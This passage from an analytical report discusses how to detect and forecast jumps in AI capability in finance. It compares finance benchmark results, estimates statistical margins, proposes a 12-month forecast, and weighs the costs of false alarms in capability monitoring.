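Models also rank differently on different tests. GPT-6 Astra leads DeepFinance but comes 31st on Finance Agent. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small comes sixth on Finance Agent but meets only 30% of the criteria on DeepFinance. The choice of test could therefore determine whether AI capability in finance appears to jump.

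GDPx's zero scores don't rule out rare successes. If finance has an average share of the 206 tasks, it has about 19. A model that failed all of them on a single try each could still have a true pass rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence.

DeepFinance shows that finance also includes work that models don't yet do at all. In one acquisition task, choosing a different closing date lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. Several frontier models noticed that the buyer could choose the date, but every attempt missed the saving. More training might not help if no attempt ever succeeds, because there would be no success to reward. Partial credit for noticing the date might help, but only if it leads the model to use the date to lower the offer.

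AI may already be improving faster at finance than at coding, though the difference in the latest results could be chance. Between Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, scores rose by 7.3 points on Mercor's accounting test and 7.7 on its professional services test, compared with 3.9 on its software test. Each score has a margin of error of four to six points.

### A forecast for finance

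The signal was complete on 1 October 2026, when Halluminate reported its sales, so the 12-month window ends on 30 September 2027. A forecast that follows the rules is that, by then, a publicly available model will be at least six months ahead of trend on Halluminate's 88 tasks, with a 90% interval entirely above zero, and at least three months ahead on a finance test from another organisation. A reasonable starting probability is about 30%, a judgement informed by the illustrative figures. This is higher than the 23% for a signal alone because finance probably also has a low but non-zero pass rate, but lower than the 44% for a signal combined with such a pass rate because developers may have bought tasks where models were already beginning to succeed.

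The second test matters because training on Halluminate's environments could raise scores on its own benchmark much more than it raises general ability in finance. Hahn and colleagues also criticise Halluminate for scoring only the final output, since correct numbers are little use to an investment committee that can't trace them to a source.

Halluminate's results come from a single date, so a forecaster first has to run the best models from several earlier quarters on the same tasks to establish a trend. All models should use the same surrounding software. Halluminate tests each model in both its native command-line software and Halluminate's own. In the banking test, switching between the two changed Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than half a point and GPT-5.2's by about two, but such changes have made a far larger difference in computer use.

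Suppose the earlier models show a trend of two points a month. From 51% in August 2026, the trend would reach 71% in June 2027. A model that month would need to score 83% to be six months ahead of the trend. A score of 75% would be only two months ahead and wouldn't count as a jump. By September 2027 a jump would require 89%, so faulty or ambiguous tasks might start to hide a real one.

The number of tasks limits the precision. If each of the 88 tasks were scored pass or fail, a score near 50% would have a 90% margin of error of about nine points, equivalent to more than four months of progress at this pace. A six-month lead would barely be detectable. DeepFinance has only 21 tasks, and the 95% interval for its best model is 17 points wide, so it would be a weak test on its own.

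One year of results can't prove a 30% forecast wrong. A firmer prediction is that in September 2027, AI performance will be further above its own trend in finance than in law. Both fields involve long documents and professional judgement, but the public signs of investment are stronger in finance. If law does as well or better against its trend, any gains in finance would more likely come from general progress or transfer than from spending on finance environments.

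### What should an alarm trigger?

The first response to an alarm should be better measurement. Within weeks, an evaluator could give current models many attempts at existing hard tasks to see whether they ever succeed. If they do, the evaluator should start building a harder test before the next models are released.

In finance, that test should check whether models act on what they find. In an example from Surge AI, a woman asks whether to sell her home in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date met the residence requirement for a tax break, but didn't warn her that she would lose the break if the sale was delayed past late August 2027. A good test would give models credit for raising that problem without being asked.

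An institute could also ask developers, in confidence, for four facts about the domain:

- the number of tasks in recent training runs, including those made in-house
- the computing used on them
- the models' pass rates at the start of training and now
- whether any tasks came from the company that made the public test

Pass rates on old and fresh tasks would show whether developers had trained on the tasks they bought and whether training was working. A high pass rate on old tasks, with no new purchases, would suggest that the alarm could end. A rapid rise in the pass rate on fresh tasks from 2% to 20% would justify more urgent testing and, in cybersecurity, warning the people who maintain important software.

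False alarms cost relatively little if the response stops there. At the usual $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain report, 100 new tasks cost $20,000 to $200,000. Long finance tasks would cost more. Paying a professional $180 an hour to spend 27 hours on each of 100 tasks costs about $490,000, not counting the cost of writing and reviewing the tasks. With 14 domains and the illustrative rates, the indicator would raise about five alarms a year, four of them false. At half a million dollars each, the false alarms would cost about $2 million a year, although the new tests would still be useful for measuring later models.

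The larger problem with false alarms is that they waste people's attention. Experts who build an unnecessary finance test have less time for biology, and developers may answer less carefully after several requests that lead nowhere. Restricting sales of environments or delaying a model would do far more harm, and an alarm that is wrong three times out of four can't justify either without direct evidence from the model.
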